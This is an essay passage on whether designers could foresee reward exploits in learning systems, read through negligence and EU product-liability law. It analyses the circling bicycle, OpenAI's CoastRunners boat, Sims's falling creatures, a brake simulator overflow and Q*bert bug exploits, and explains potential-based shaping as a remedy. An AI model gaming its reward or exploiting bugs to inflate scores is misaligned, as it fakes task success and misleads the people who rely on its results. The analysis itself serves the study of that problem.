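Designers often say they did what everyone in the field was doing. An American court, the Second Circuit, heard this defence in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928 two tugs, the Hooper and the Montrose, were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York. At about midnight, in fair weather, they passed the Delaware Breakwater, where they could have sheltered. Two of the barges sank in a gale the next day. The tugs had no working radio receivers, so they had missed the weather warnings. Four other tugs on the same route had reliable radios and avoided the storm, according to Casebriefs.

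The owner lost even though such tugs did not yet generally carry radios. Learned Hand, who also wrote this opinion, accepted that common practice is usually reasonable, but said that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new and available devices. The Second Circuit held that courts make the final decision about what care is required, because some precautions are so important that omitting them is inexcusable even if everyone does it.

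English law gave professional practice more weight in Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee (1957). Doctors had given John Bolam electroconvulsive therapy without a muscle relaxant, and the convulsions broke bones in his hips. Doctors disagreed about relaxants, which made fractures less likely but carried a small risk of death. The judge told the jury that doctors are not negligent if they follow a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper, even if other doctors would have acted differently. The jury found for the hospital. The House of Lords qualified the test in Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority (1997), saying that a court may reject expert opinion that has no logical basis.

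The facts of the cases explain part of the difference between the two approaches. In Bolam, experts had weighed risks on both sides, while a radio receiver posed no comparable danger. A judge can also understand the value of a weather forecast more easily than the dangers of a drug. The Bolam test would help the designer of a reward function who made a considered choice that other competent researchers defended at the time, such as rewarding a game-playing program with the game's own score. It would help much less if everyone used the score only because it was available.

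The four tugs with radios suggest a practical test for claims about common practice. If some people in the field were already taking a precaution, it was available, and a designer who did not take it needs a better reason than habit. If nobody was taking it, the critic has to show that the whole field was behind, which is harder to do without relying on hindsight.

### Defects that nobody could have discovered

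Unlike negligence law, the European Union's product liability law, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), requires a manufacturer to pay for harm caused by a defective product even if the manufacturer was not careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. But the manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that the "objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" was too limited for anyone to have discovered the defect.

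This defence is harder to establish than reasonable care. The manufacturer has to prove it, and neither its own ignorance nor its competitors' is relevant. The 1985 directive covered only what people could have known when the product entered circulation. The new directive also covers what they could have known while the product remains under the manufacturer's control, including while the manufacturer can still supply software updates. A company that can update its system therefore cannot rely on what people knew when it was first released.

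The directive treats software as a product, and its introductory text counts developers of AI systems as manufacturers (DataGuidance, 2024). It excludes free and open-source software that nobody developed or supplied commercially. The directive covers death, injury, property damage and the loss of data that people do not use for work, so an absurd lens design in a research project would not qualify.

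The new rules apply to products that reach the market or enter service from 9 December 2026. The 1985 directive still governs older products, so courts will use both sets of rules for years.

The defence will vary by country. Member states may keep existing laws that hold manufacturers liable even for undiscoverable defects if they notify the European Commission by 9 December 2026. They may also introduce new exceptions to the defence, but only for specific categories of products and only if the exceptions are proportionate and serve the public interest. Under the old directive, Finland and Luxembourg removed the defence altogether, and Spain removed it for food and medicines.

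The word "discovered" matters for reward exploits because an exploit that a trial run would have exposed was discoverable, even if nobody could have predicted it. The defence would then fail, although the designer might still have a good answer to a negligence claim if a trial run would have been too expensive. The defence would fit better if the exploit appeared only in rare conditions that no available test could reproduce.

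Under the European Union's product liability directive, a product is not defective solely because a better one has since appeared. Similarly, American courts generally do not allow repairs made after an accident to be used as proof of negligence.

### Is unpredictable behaviour foreseeable?

Rane argues that if learning systems are known to behave in unexpected ways, unexpected behaviour is itself foreseeable, and cites an American case from 1949, United Novelty Co. v. Daniels. A company had a young man clean its coin-operated machines with petrol in a room with a lit gas heater. A rat ran out of a machine with petrol on its fur, caught fire at the heater and ran back inside, and the machine exploded. The company was liable because anyone could have foreseen that petrol near a flame might explode, even if nobody could have foreseen the burning rat. Rane concludes that it should not matter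 which surprising thing an AI system does, because erratic behaviour is a foreseeable risk, and that people should deploy such systems only with reasonable precautions, if at all.

A similar argument had failed in Doughty. The trial judge reasoned that everyone knew some substances would explode in such heat, so the factory had a duty to keep out anything that could in fact explode, even a substance it had no reason to suspect. Lord Justice Diplock answered that the factory could then use the furnace only at its own peril, since the whole purpose of the furnace was to have things put into it. Likewise, the whole purpose of training is to let a system search for behaviour that earns more reward. If knowing that some reward functions lead to exploits were enough to establish fault, designers would be at fault for every exploit, however careful they had been.

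Rane's argument is more convincing when the general risk calls for a specific precaution. Keeping petrol away from a lit heater prevents explosions whether or not a rat is involved, and keeping an untested system away from the public prevents harm from many different exploits. The argument therefore supports a duty to test and contain these systems more than a duty to predict what they will do.

In *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022) suggest making exploits more foreseeable by requiring designers to keep a "reward report". It would record what the system is supposed to optimise, which alternatives the designers considered and how the system might fail, and the designers would update it as the system's behaviour changed. In the paper's example, a fleet of self-driving cars learns to game the traffic signals in a residential area. The fault might lie with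 the designers if they had failed to document this possibility, with the city if it had approved the fleet despite the documentation, or with the fleet's managers if they had hidden the report.

Such a report would also show what its authors expected before anything went wrong. But it could discourage honesty. Gilbert and colleagues acknowledge that greater transparency could shift liability onto the producer, so a company might prefer not to list a danger it did not intend to address.

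The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) explains his argument that we normally hold manufacturers responsible for defects in their products, but the manufacturer of a learning machine lacks the necessary control. Matthias wrote that the manufacturer "is in principle not capable of predicting the future machine behaviour" (quoted in Mukherjee and Chang, 2026, *Operational Agency*). The user cannot predict it either, and the machine is not a person who could be held responsible. Society must then either give up such machines or accept that sometimes nobody is responsible for what they do.

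The rule in Hughes weakens this argument considerably. The Post Office could not have predicted the explosion, but it was liable because it could have predicted burns. If designers can be responsible without predicting a machine's exact behaviour, its unpredictability does not automatically remove that responsibility. A gap in responsibility exists only where the kind of harm was unforeseeable or no reasonable precaution would have helped.

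Such gaps also existed long before learning machines. Because nobody had been at fault, Mr Blyth paid for his own flood damage and Doughty lost the £150 that the trial judge had awarded him. In 2015 the philosopher Deborah Johnson replied to the responsibility-gap argument that whether anyone is responsible for a technology depends on the arrangements people make, not on how complicated it is. Legislators can make manufacturers compensate victims without proof of fault, as the European Union has done for defective products, but this liability does not show that anybody deserves blame.

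Mukherjee and Chang prefer to trace the fault to people. They propose that courts examine a system's goals, its ability to predict consequences and its safety features as evidence of what its developers, deployers and users intended, foresaw and took care to prevent. This could show, for example, that a developer left out an obvious safeguard, but because courts would examine the system after the harm, the safeguard might seem obvious only in hindsight.

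Krook discusses AI agents that commit crimes by hiring people online, and wants the agents' users to be strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge. This would narrow the gap, though courts would have to decide when a risk became common knowledge.

Lawyers' use of chatbots shows how quickly that can happen. In Mata v. Avianca, lawyers filed a brief that cited six judicial opinions invented by ChatGPT. Lawyers in the early cases often said they had not known a chatbot could do this. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues, 2026) argues that this excuse has become much weaker since 2024, because the American Bar Association and several state bars have told lawyers to understand the tools' limitations before using them. The paper cites Fletcher v. Experian, a 2026 decision of the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit, as a sign that courts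 can use existing doctrine to punish lawyers for not checking a chatbot's output.

Claims against the companies that design algorithms are at an earlier stage. In Nazario v. ByteDance, a New York trial court allowed claims for negligence and defective design of an algorithm to go ahead. The court found the claims legally arguable but did not decide whether the company should have foreseen the harm. California's 2025 law on frontier AI also uses the language of foreseeability, defining a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a developer's model will contribute to mass casualties or to more than $1 billion in damage.

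Restrepo and colleagues also argue mathematically that invented citations are a foreseeable engineering risk and not a random glitch. They model a chatbot as a single attention head, the component that sets how much weight each earlier word gets when the chatbot generates the next one. In this simplified model, the output switches from sound legal reasoning to invented cases at a point they can calculate. But an outcome can be completely determined and still unforeseeable to the people involved. The asbestos cover in Doughty would have caused an eruption every time anyone put it into the bath, but nobody had discovered this in over 20 years of use.

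## The bicycle of 1998 and the racing boat of 2016

One computer program learned to ride a bicycle, and another learned to race a boat in a video game. Both went in circles because they could collect rewards repeatedly without reaching the finish. A designer could have predicted the bicycle's circles from the reward function alone, but predicting the boat's also required detailed knowledge of the game.

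### Circling on a bicycle

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle while riding it to a goal 1,000 metres away. If the only reward had been at the goal, an untrained program would have kept falling over and almost never reached it, so it would have had almost no reward to learn from.

The usual remedy is reward shaping, which means adding rewards for apparent progress. The idea comes from animal training. In *Shaping*, a set of lecture slides, Parr (2024) gives the example of teaching a dog to fetch slippers. The trainer first rewards the dog for going into the closet, then for going near the slippers, then for picking them up, and finally for bringing them. The trainer keeps changing what earns a reward, which Parr doubts is practical for robots. If nobody adjusts the rewards, a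 program can keep collecting the early ones forever.

Randløv and Alstrøm's first reward function had this weakness. They rewarded the program for riding towards the goal "but did not punish it for driving away from it", as they explain in a passage quoted in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), slides for a University of Toronto course. As a result, the program rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

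To see why circling was rewarded, suppose that the program earned 1 point for every metre the bicycle got closer to the goal. (The real scale may have been different.) A circle with a radius of 50 metres brings the bicycle about 100 metres closer to a distant goal and then takes it 100 metres away again. Each lap earns about 100 points, because no points are deducted for moving away. Riding straight to a goal 1,000 metres away earns 1,000 points for the approach, and then the ride is over. The circling bicycle earns as much in ten laps and can carry on.

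However, a lap of that size is about 314 metres long, so circling earns only about a third of a point per metre ridden, compared with a full point for riding straight. A program that gave little weight to distant rewards would have done better to head for the goal. A designer could therefore tell from the reward function that circling would earn points, but not that the program would settle on it. It probably did so partly because it could circle before it had learned to hold a course.

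In the quoted explanation, Randløv and Alstrøm don't say what they had expected. They wrote that such behaviour "was actually rewarded", which they seem to have worked out after watching the bicycle. They warned that riding to a goal was "not as straightforward as it may seem", but the reason they gave was the need to balance and steer at the same time. Their explanation also suggests a fix, which is to penalize riding away. The circling happened in their first experiments, and they report in their abstract that they went on to solve the combined problem.

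Later writers have changed the story. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) has the bicycle circling the goal instead of the starting point. Parr describes a bonus for balancing, which could outweigh the reward for arriving if turning towards the goal risked a fall. That flaw would be harder to spot, because the designer would have to compare the sizes of two rewards and estimate the risk of falling. In Randløv and Alstrøm's version, the designer only had to ask what happened when the bicycle rode away from the goal.

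A competent designer could have asked that question in 1998. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto published the standard textbook on reinforcement learning that year. They warned against rewarding subgoals because a program might find a way to achieve them "without achieving the real goal", a passage quoted in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*. Randløv and Alstrøm may not have seen the book in time, but they didn't need it to notice that a round trip would earn a net positive reward.

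Hindsight still makes the mistake look simpler than it was. Klassen's slides show the bicycle as a row of positions with arrows between them, which makes the loop obvious. Randløv and Alstrøm were trying to keep the bicycle from falling over as well as steer it. Their loop was probably foreseeable, but missing it in a first experiment was a small fault, because a trial run exposed it and nobody was hurt.

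### Extra rewards that cannot pay for a loop

A year later, *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) showed how to add rewards without changing which behaviour is best. It traced some "well-known 'bugs'" in reward shaping to extra rewards that did not have the right form. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) retells another example from the 1999 paper, in which a soccer robot rewarded for touching the ball learned to stand next to it and vibrate.

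Their result applies to tasks in which a program moves from one state to another and receives a reward at each step. A state is a complete description of the situation, such as the bicycle's position, speed and angle. Later rewards count for less, because a reward that arrives $t$ steps from now is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1.

The designer first chooses a potential function $\Phi$, which gives every state a number. States that seem closer to success should get higher numbers. The extra reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ is then

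$$F(s,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Ng and colleagues proved that the best behaviour with this extra reward is also the best behaviour without it, and vice versa. The reason is that the extra rewards cancel out along the way. Over $n$ steps, their discounted sum is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\gamma^t\left[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^n\Phi(s_n)-\Phi(s_0)$$

Every state in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel. For a given number of steps, only the first and last states affect the total, so it makes no difference whether the program went straight or in circles. If the task never ends and $\gamma$ is below 1, the term $\gamma^n\Phi(s_n)$ shrinks to zero, provided the potentials are bounded. This leaves $-\Phi(s_0)$, which the program can't influence because it depends only on the starting state. If $\gamma$ is 1, the proof assumes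 that every run eventually reaches the same final state, so the total is again the same whatever the program does.

Suppose a bicycle's distance to the goal goes 3, 2, 1, 2, 3 over one lap. The table compares a reward of 1 for each step closer with a potential equal to minus the distance.

| Step | Reward of 1 for getting closer | Potential, $\gamma = 1$ | Potential, $\gamma = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
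| From 3 to 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.2 |
| From 2 to 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| From 1 to 2 | 0 | −1 | −0.8 |
| From 2 to 3 | 0 | −1 | −0.7 |
| Whole lap | 2 | 0 | 1.03 after discounting |

The simple reward pays 2 for every lap, for ever. With the potential and no discounting, the lap pays nothing.

The loop's discounted total of 1.03, in the last column, is the same as a bicycle would receive by waiting at distance 3 for four steps, with a reward of 0.3 at each step before discounting. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, says that no cycle of states yields a net benefit from this kind of shaping. With discounting, this means that going round gains nothing over staying put.

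In Klassen's example, the task itself takes away 1 point for each step and gives 100 for reaching the goal. The designer adds 3 points for each step in the right direction, so a step forward now earns 2 while a step back still loses 1. Going forward and back earns 1 point each time, and a program that repeats this forever earns more than one that goes to the goal. If the designer instead uses a potential that rises by 3 with each position toward the goal, a step back loses 4. Going forward and back then loses 2 points, as it did before the designer added anything.

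Wiewiora found that, for a common family of learning methods, adding a potential-based reward has the same effect as raising the program's initial estimate of each state's value by $\Phi$. This helps explain why the method works, since the extra reward is a first guess that experience can correct. A bad guess does not change which behaviour is best, but it can make learning very slow, so the designer still has to choose the potential carefully.

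Ng and colleagues also showed that no other form of extra reward is safe in every task. Another kind of bonus may still be harmless in a particular task, but the designer can't rule out an exploit without knowing more about that task. *Reward Shaping*, a set of online course notes, adds that this half of the result needed an extra assumption about how states follow one another, which later work weakened. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) accordingly suggests looking for added rewards and then asking whether the designers followed a known safe method or have a persuasive argument that the added rewards are safe.

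*Learning to Navigate in Cities Without a Map* (2018) shows what such an argument can look like. A program had to find its way through street-level photographs to a goal, and counted as having arrived when it came within 100 metres. To help it learn, the designers also gave it part of the reward earlier. If $d$ is the distance to the goal in metres, this part was

$$\max\left(0,\ \min\left(1,\ \frac{200-d}{100}\right)\right)$$

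At 150 metres, for example, the program received half the reward for arriving. The designers realised that it might learn to collect these early rewards around the goal instead of going there, so they gave each one only once per location, and only if the program was getting closer. They also noticed that a longer route could still earn slightly more than a short one, and they reported only the rewards for arriving.

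These designers foresaw the kind of exploit that had caught Randløv and Alstrøm 20 years earlier, and they prevented the loop with two conditions. They did not use a potential, so Parr's remark that "everybody changed how they do shaping" after 1999 is an exaggeration. But by then the danger was familiar enough that a designer could guard against it with only a brief mention in a technical appendix.

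The theorem only guarantees that the added rewards do no damage. If the original reward function is wrong, a program with potential-based shaping will still learn the wrong behaviour, and may learn it faster.

### The boat in the lagoon

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild*, written by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei in December 2016, describes the most famous looping exploit. The company had been training programs on CoastRunners, a video game about a boat race. Most players try to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats. But the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and does not directly reward progress around the course.

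OpenAI used the score as the reward because it assumed, Clark and Amodei write, that a player's score would "reflect the informal goal of finishing the race". For the same reason, it had included CoastRunners in an internal benchmark of how well learning programs play racing games.

The program found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing its movements to hit them just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track, but still scored higher than is possible by completing the course normally, and on average 20% higher than human players. Clark and Amodei call the behaviour unexpected.

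The game's makers wrote the scoring rule, and nothing suggests it was a bad one for their purposes. Human players already know that the aim of a race is to finish, so the points only had to make the race more entertaining. OpenAI became the designer of the reward when it chose to use the same score to train a program that had no knowledge of races.

Later accounts tend to blur the difference between the two cases. Krakovna and colleagues, in DeepMind's 2020 article, write that the boat-racing program "was given a shaping reward for hitting green blocks along the race track". That suggests the designers already had a reward for finishing and added a bonus to speed up learning, as Randløv and Alstrøm did with the bicycle. In OpenAI's account, the program was rewarded for its game score, and there was no separate reward for finishing the race.

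The difference matters for judging fault. A designer who added the targets as a bonus in 2016 would have ignored a 17-year-old theorem about exactly this problem. OpenAI's mistake was to trust a score that somebody else had written for another purpose. The theorem would not have corrected that mistake, because adding potential-based shaping to the game's score would still have left circling as the better strategy. DeepMind's description can be defended if the targets are treated as a shaping reward for the race that OpenAI had in mind, although OpenAI never wrote down a reward for that race.

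The AI Incident Database's *Incident 65* names OpenAI as both the system's developer and the party it harmed. One of the entry's classifications puts the case under "Specification", meaning that the system's behaviour did not match what its designer wanted. Another, machine-generated classification gives the main cause as "AI". The first is fairer, since the program did what its reward function favoured.

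### What OpenAI could have known

By December 2016, programs that circled for reward were a published and well-known kind of exploit. The bicycle example was 18 years old, and Klassen had presented it to a university class on 24 November 2016, four weeks before OpenAI's post, to show that the problem "isn't just a contrived artificial example".

Amodei in particular knew about reward exploits. Six months earlier, while at Google Brain, he had been the first author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), a survey that became one of the best-known papers in the field. The paper devotes a chapter to "reward hacking", and its running example is an imaginary robot that cleans an office. If the robot earns reward for cleaning up messes, it may make more messes to clean up, which is the same kind of loop as the boat's.

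The survey also describes the faulty assumption behind the CoastRunners benchmark. Amodei and colleagues explain that a measure can seem closely related to success and then stop being so once a system optimises it strongly. For example, a designer might notice that a cleaning robot usually gets more done when it uses more bleach, and reward it for using bleach. The robot might then pour the bleach down the drain. The CoastRunners score was such a measure, because it went along with finishing the race as long as the players were people who wanted to finish. The survey also mentions that learning programs were already exploiting glitches to win video games.

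This is strong evidence that OpenAI could have foreseen the kind of exploit. If foreseeing the kind of harm is enough, as it was for the paraffin lamp in Hughes, the case against OpenAI looks good. But the general knowledge helped little. Few people in 2016 had thought harder about reward exploits than Amodei, yet he and Clark still described the result as unexpected in their post. They may have considered a loop and meant only that they hadn't expected the one in the lagoon. But they said they had assumed the score would reflect finishing the race, and any loop would have contradicted that.

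Amodei and colleagues had already rejected the idea that bad reward functions simply reflect "failures in competence by individual designers". They argue that general causes make it hard to choose the right measure, and that research should address those causes. They had some reason to favor this view, since they were trying to persuade other researchers to work on the problem. A designer can still be blamed even if the view is correct, because a danger that has a general cause and keeps recurring is a reason for every designer to take routine precautions. The survey's suggestions include practical testing.

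### The sum that a designer would have had to do

The best argument for OpenAI is that the boat's loop scored well only because of where the targets were and how quickly they reappeared. An example with invented numbers shows how much these details matter.

Suppose a game lasts at most 180 seconds and each target is worth 10 points. A boat that completes the course hits 40 targets and scores 400. Another boat takes 20 seconds to reach the lagoon and then circles for the remaining 160 seconds. The three targets there reappear every 10 seconds, so the boat completes 16 laps at 30 points each and scores 480. Circling therefore scores 20% more than finishing, the same margin by which OpenAI reported that its agent outscored human players.

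Now suppose that the targets take 13 seconds to come back. The boat has time for only 12 full laps and scores 360, so finishing is better. Finishing is also better if the lagoon contains two targets instead of three, because 16 laps then earn only 320 points. In general, if $k$ targets come back every $\tau$ seconds, $T$ is the length of the game, $t_0$ is the time it takes to reach the lagoon, and a full course contains $N$ targets of the same value, then circling is better when approximately

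$$\frac{k\,(T-t_0)}{\tau} > N$$

To do this calculation in advance, a designer would have had to know that the targets came back. Someone who plays the game as intended drives past each target and may never see it return. The designer would also have needed to find three targets close together, time their return, and check that the boat could turn tightly enough to hit them all. Finally, the designer would have had to work out whether fires and collisions would end the game or slow the boat too much.

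None of these facts was in the reward function. A designer could not have told from the rule "10 points per target" whether circling or finishing scored more. The bicycle's rule, however, was enough to show that every closed loop earned a net positive reward, wherever the bicycle was and whichever way it turned.

The margin in CoastRunners was also small. Assuming nearly all of the program's points came from the lagoon, its score would have been about the same as the human average if each lap had taken a fifth longer. With a slightly different layout, OpenAI's program might have finished the race, and nobody would have written about the scoring rule, even though it would have been just as badly suited to its purpose.

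Comparing the total reward for two courses of action is a useful check on any reward function, but here a designer could have spotted the risk more simply, by asking whether the boat could keep scoring without finishing. Someone who knew the literature had good reason to ask this, and could have found the answer by stopping the boat beside a target for a minute. If the target reappeared, the designer would know that driving in a loop might earn a high reward, even without knowing where to loop.

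Somebody at OpenAI could reasonably have been expected to realise that a program could collect points without racing, since the game, according to the post, gave no direct reward for progress, but nobody could reasonably have been expected to predict the three targets in the lagoon. The omission is easy to excuse, because training the program and watching it probably took less effort than any other way of finding out. Amodei and colleagues had written that, in the simple systems of the time, designers could often correct such problems during development without much harm. The boat was a problem of this kind, since it was on fire only in a video game.

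Watching the program play was essential, though, because its score, 20% above human players, would have been misleading on its own. Krakovna and colleagues point out that when researchers use games only to compare learning algorithms, it doesn't matter whether a program wins through a loophole. But OpenAI's benchmark was meant to measure performance on racing games in particular, so anyone who saw only the score in a table of results would have concluded that the program was good at racing.

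### Repairs for the boat

The bicycle needed one more term in its reward function, but Clark and Amodei don't report a corrected reward for CoastRunners. They suggest taking more care with reward functions and propose three lines of research. A program could learn by imitating people, nearly all of whom try to finish the race. People could also rate the program's attempts, and Clark and Amodei think that a very small amount of feedback might have stopped the circling. Or a program could play many similar games and learn that the goal of a race is usually to finish. They warn that a program trained in this way on racing games with only a small penalty for leaving the road might treat leaving the road as unimportant even where it is dangerous.

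The work of Ng and colleagues contained a simpler repair. According to Klassen, one of their experiments used a grid in which a program had to collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. The description of each state included how many flags the program had already collected, and the potential rose with that number, so going back to the same flag earned nothing.

OpenAI could have treated the targets the same way by rewarding the boat only once for each one. In the invented example, the lagoon would then be worth 30 points and the full course still 400. The designer would need to know which target the boat had hit, and the game's score does not show that.

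Amodei and colleagues had also suggested capping reward, and noted that the cap might have to apply to the total instead of to each step. In the example, a cap of 400 points would make circling and finishing earn the same amount, so the program would have no reason to prefer finishing. Rewarding each target only once would work better, but the reward still wouldn't depend on whether the boat beat the others to the finish.

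## Evolved creatures and programs that surprised their makers

Many designers besides Clark and Amodei have reported that a result surprised them. Lehman and colleagues, whose collection includes the 23-metre lens, asked for such stories on mailing lists for researchers who work with simulated evolution. They received 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes about the work of more than 50 researchers, first online in 2018 and then in a journal in 2020. Everyone who wrote a chosen submission became a co-author.

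Some anecdotes in the collection are about fitness functions that rewarded the wrong thing, and others are about bugs that evolution exposed in software or hardware. The rest describe legitimate solutions better than anyone had expected, or results that happened to resemble something in biology. Reward exploits come mainly from the first two groups.

Lehman and colleagues define surprise as observing an outcome that "significantly differs from expectations", whether those expectations come from intuition, past experience or theory. They ask readers to allow for hindsight bias, and they argue that experimenters are "well situated to objectively report on their subjective experience of surprise".

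That is reasonable as a claim about the experimenters' feelings, which only they can report, but it doesn't give them any special authority on what a competent designer would have expected.

### Creatures that fell over

One of the best-known stories is about Karl Sims, who evolved virtual creatures in 1994. Their bodies were made of connected blocks, and small neural networks moved the joints. To breed creatures that could walk, Sims scored each one by its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds of life. He hoped for limbs or snake-like movements, but the creatures became tall and rigid and fell over, and some turned somersaults to travel further.

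A rough calculation shows why this paid. Suppose that a stiff pole of height $h$ topples without its foot slipping. Its centre of mass moves sideways by $h/2$, so its average speed over $T$ seconds is

$$\frac{h}{2T}$$

Over ten seconds, a 10-metre pole with no muscles or brain scores 0.5 metres per second by falling over, and a 20-metre pole scores 1 metre per second. One mutation can lengthen a block, but walking requires several joints to work together. A designer could have found this flaw by asking what a creature would score if it did nothing. That is about as easy as asking what happens when the bicycle rides away from the goal.

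Sims fixed the problem by letting each creature settle before the test began. The simulation first ran without friction or muscle forces until the creature's centre of mass stopped sinking.

Sims scored swimming more carefully. The score used the creature's greatest distance from its starting point, which favoured swimming straight over circling. Speed near the end of the test also counted for more, so a single push at the start was not enough. Sims may have thought of these rules in advance or added them after watching some bad swimmers. Either way, he had published a guard against circling four years before Randløv and Alstrøm described their bicycle.

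The creatures also exploited the simulated physics. Lehman and colleagues report that Sims first calculated movement with Euler's method, which advances the simulation in short steps and treats speeds and forces as constant within each step. This causes errors that grow with fast movement. In the simplest case, a part swings on a spring at $\omega$ radians per second, and each step of length $\Delta t$ multiplies its energy by

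$$1+\omega^2(\Delta t)^2$$

When a part swings ten times as fast, its percentage gain in energy at each simulation step is a hundred times as large. Some swimmers evolved small body parts that twitched quickly, and the added energy drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds. Some jumpers knocked two corners of their own bodies together, which triggered an error in the collision code and threw them into the air.

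Sims's three exploits differed in how foreseeable they were. A designer could have predicted falling over from the fitness function. The energy error was a well-known weakness of Euler's method, so someone who knew numerical methods could have predicted that fast movements would cause trouble. The collision error was an unknown mistake in the code, and a designer could have guarded against it only by expecting bugs in general.

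Sims came to expect such exploits, and warned in print in 1994 that evolving creatures would inevitably find and exploit any bug that leaked energy. *Evolved Virtual Creatures* (Sims, 1994), a web page about a video of the project, also mentions outtakes that show "unexpected methods of cheating". This suggests that the surprise was real and not something Sims added to the story decades later.

### An aircraft brake that recorded no force

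In 1997 the software engineer Robert Feldt used simulated evolution to write control programs for a brake that stops landing aircraft. The aircraft hooks a cable attached to two drums, and the program sets the braking force on the drums. Feldt expected the problem to take many generations, but nearly perfect programs appeared almost immediately, even for heavy bombers.

Feldt became suspicious and looked for a bug in the evolutionary algorithm, found none, and then checked the simulator. Some programs braked so violently that the force was too large for the computer to store, and the simulator sometimes recorded it as zero. A force of zero meant no strain on the aircraft, the cable or the pilot, so these programs earned perfect scores.

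A designer could not have found this flaw by reading the fitness function, because the error was in the simulator. *Genetic Programming as an Explorative Tool in Early Software Development Phases* (Feldt, 1999) describes a version of the function that sensibly penalised programs for stopping the aircraft too late or for putting too much force on the cable, the hook or the pilot. The article describes the simulator as an existing one that somebody had translated from one programming language to another. Ordinary control software would probably never have braked hard enough to reveal the error.

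Basic physics could have exposed it, however. The brake had to stop aircraft with up to 88.1 million joules of energy within 335 metres. Since energy equals force times distance, the average force on such an aircraft must be at least

$$\frac{8.81\times10^7\ \text{J}}{335\ \text{m}} \approx 263{,}000\ \text{N}$$

A simulated landing that stopped the aircraft with almost no force was therefore physically impossible. The designer could have added an automatic check for such results without knowing about numerical overflow. That would have been a reasonable precaution, though it is much easier to think of in hindsight.

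Feldt had seen the strange result and still looked in the wrong place first, much as the wharf's owners in The Wagon Mound insisted that the ship must have spilled petrol. This search is better evidence that the flaw was hard to foresee than a statement of surprise is, although the story of the search comes from the same account, published about 20 years later.

Some details of that account are doubtful. Lehman and colleagues place the brake on an aircraft carrier, while Feldt's 1999 article places it on a runway. They also say that numbers too large to store "roll over to zero", but standard floating-point numbers become infinite. Dividing by infinity gives zero, so the explanation may just leave out a step. The 1999 article doesn't mention the overflow. Many of the 400 evolved programs it reports on failed some of their 10,000 test landings, so Feldt had presumably fixed the bug by then.

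### Two exploits in Q*bert

In the video game Q*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes, changing their colours and avoiding enemies. *Back to Basics* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2018) used a simple evolutionary method to train programs to play Q*bert and seven other Atari games, measuring their performance by the game's score.

One program repeatedly lured an enemy to the edge of the pyramid and jumped off. The enemy followed and died, which earned the program points. Chrabaszcz and colleagues wrote that the program lost a life each time but won enough points to gain another. Lehman and colleagues, a group that includes Chrabaszcz and Hutter, say instead that the game did not count the jump as a lost life, and that this was a known bug.

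Whether the designer could have foreseen the loop depends on which explanation is right. If the points earned a new life, the game was working normally, and the designer could have discovered the loop by comparing the points awarded for an enemy with the points needed for a new life. If the loop depended on a bug, the designer could not have found it from the rules, but could have searched for known bugs in the game.

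In the second exploit, the program completed the first level and then jumped from cube to cube, apparently at random. Instead of moving on to the next level, the game made the cubes blink and raised the score to nearly a million. The researchers could not explain why. The previous record for a program was around 24,000.

Lehman and colleagues say that even the game's original developers did not know about this bug, but add that those developers had worked on a different version. The BBC's *AI finds novel way to beat classic Q*bert Atari video game* quotes one of them, Warren Davis, who worked on the arcade game. He did not know the code of the version the researchers used, and doubted that the arcade game would behave the same way. His surprise therefore reveals little about what the programmers of the Atari version knew. It is more telling that people had played the game for decades without,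 as far as anyone knows, finding the trick.

The bug was also hard to find by experiment. Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained three programs with their main settings and tested each in 30 games. The average scores were 263,242, 16,673 and 5,137, so probably only the first program had learned the trick. Even that program scored poorly in 22 of its 30 games. Based on these results, a designer who trained one program and watched one game would have had about a one in eleven chance of seeing the exploit. The sample is too small for a precise estimate, but a trial run can easily miss an exploit.

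The researchers are hard to fault. They wanted to compare training methods, watched the programs play, and published what they saw. They presented the exploits as a strength of their method. But a reader who saw only the average score of 263,242 would have got a false idea of how well the program played Q*bert.

### A robot that walked on its elbows

A surprising result can also be a success. In *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014), Cully, Clune and colleagues wanted a six-legged robot to keep walking after an injury. They used simulated evolution to prepare a large collection of gaits. A damaged robot could then try the most promising ones until it found one that worked, which usually took about a minute.

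To make the gaits varied, the team classified them by how much of the time each foot touched the ground, using five levels from 0% to 100%. With six feet, there were $5^6 = 15{,}625$ combinations, and the algorithm looked for the fastest gait in each. One combination required all six feet to stay off the ground, which the team thought was impossible. But the algorithm found a gait in which the simulated robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

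The team had asked for a fast gait in which the feet never touched the ground and got one, so elbow walking was not an exploit. They had wrongly assumed that a robot with its feet in the air could not be using its legs. Designers make the same kind of mistake when they write a faulty reward function. Cully and colleagues suggest describing gaits by how much each leg is involved, and foot contact was a poor measure of this because the elbows are part of the legs. Elbow walking would have been an exploit if the team had needed a gait for a robot with six useless legs.

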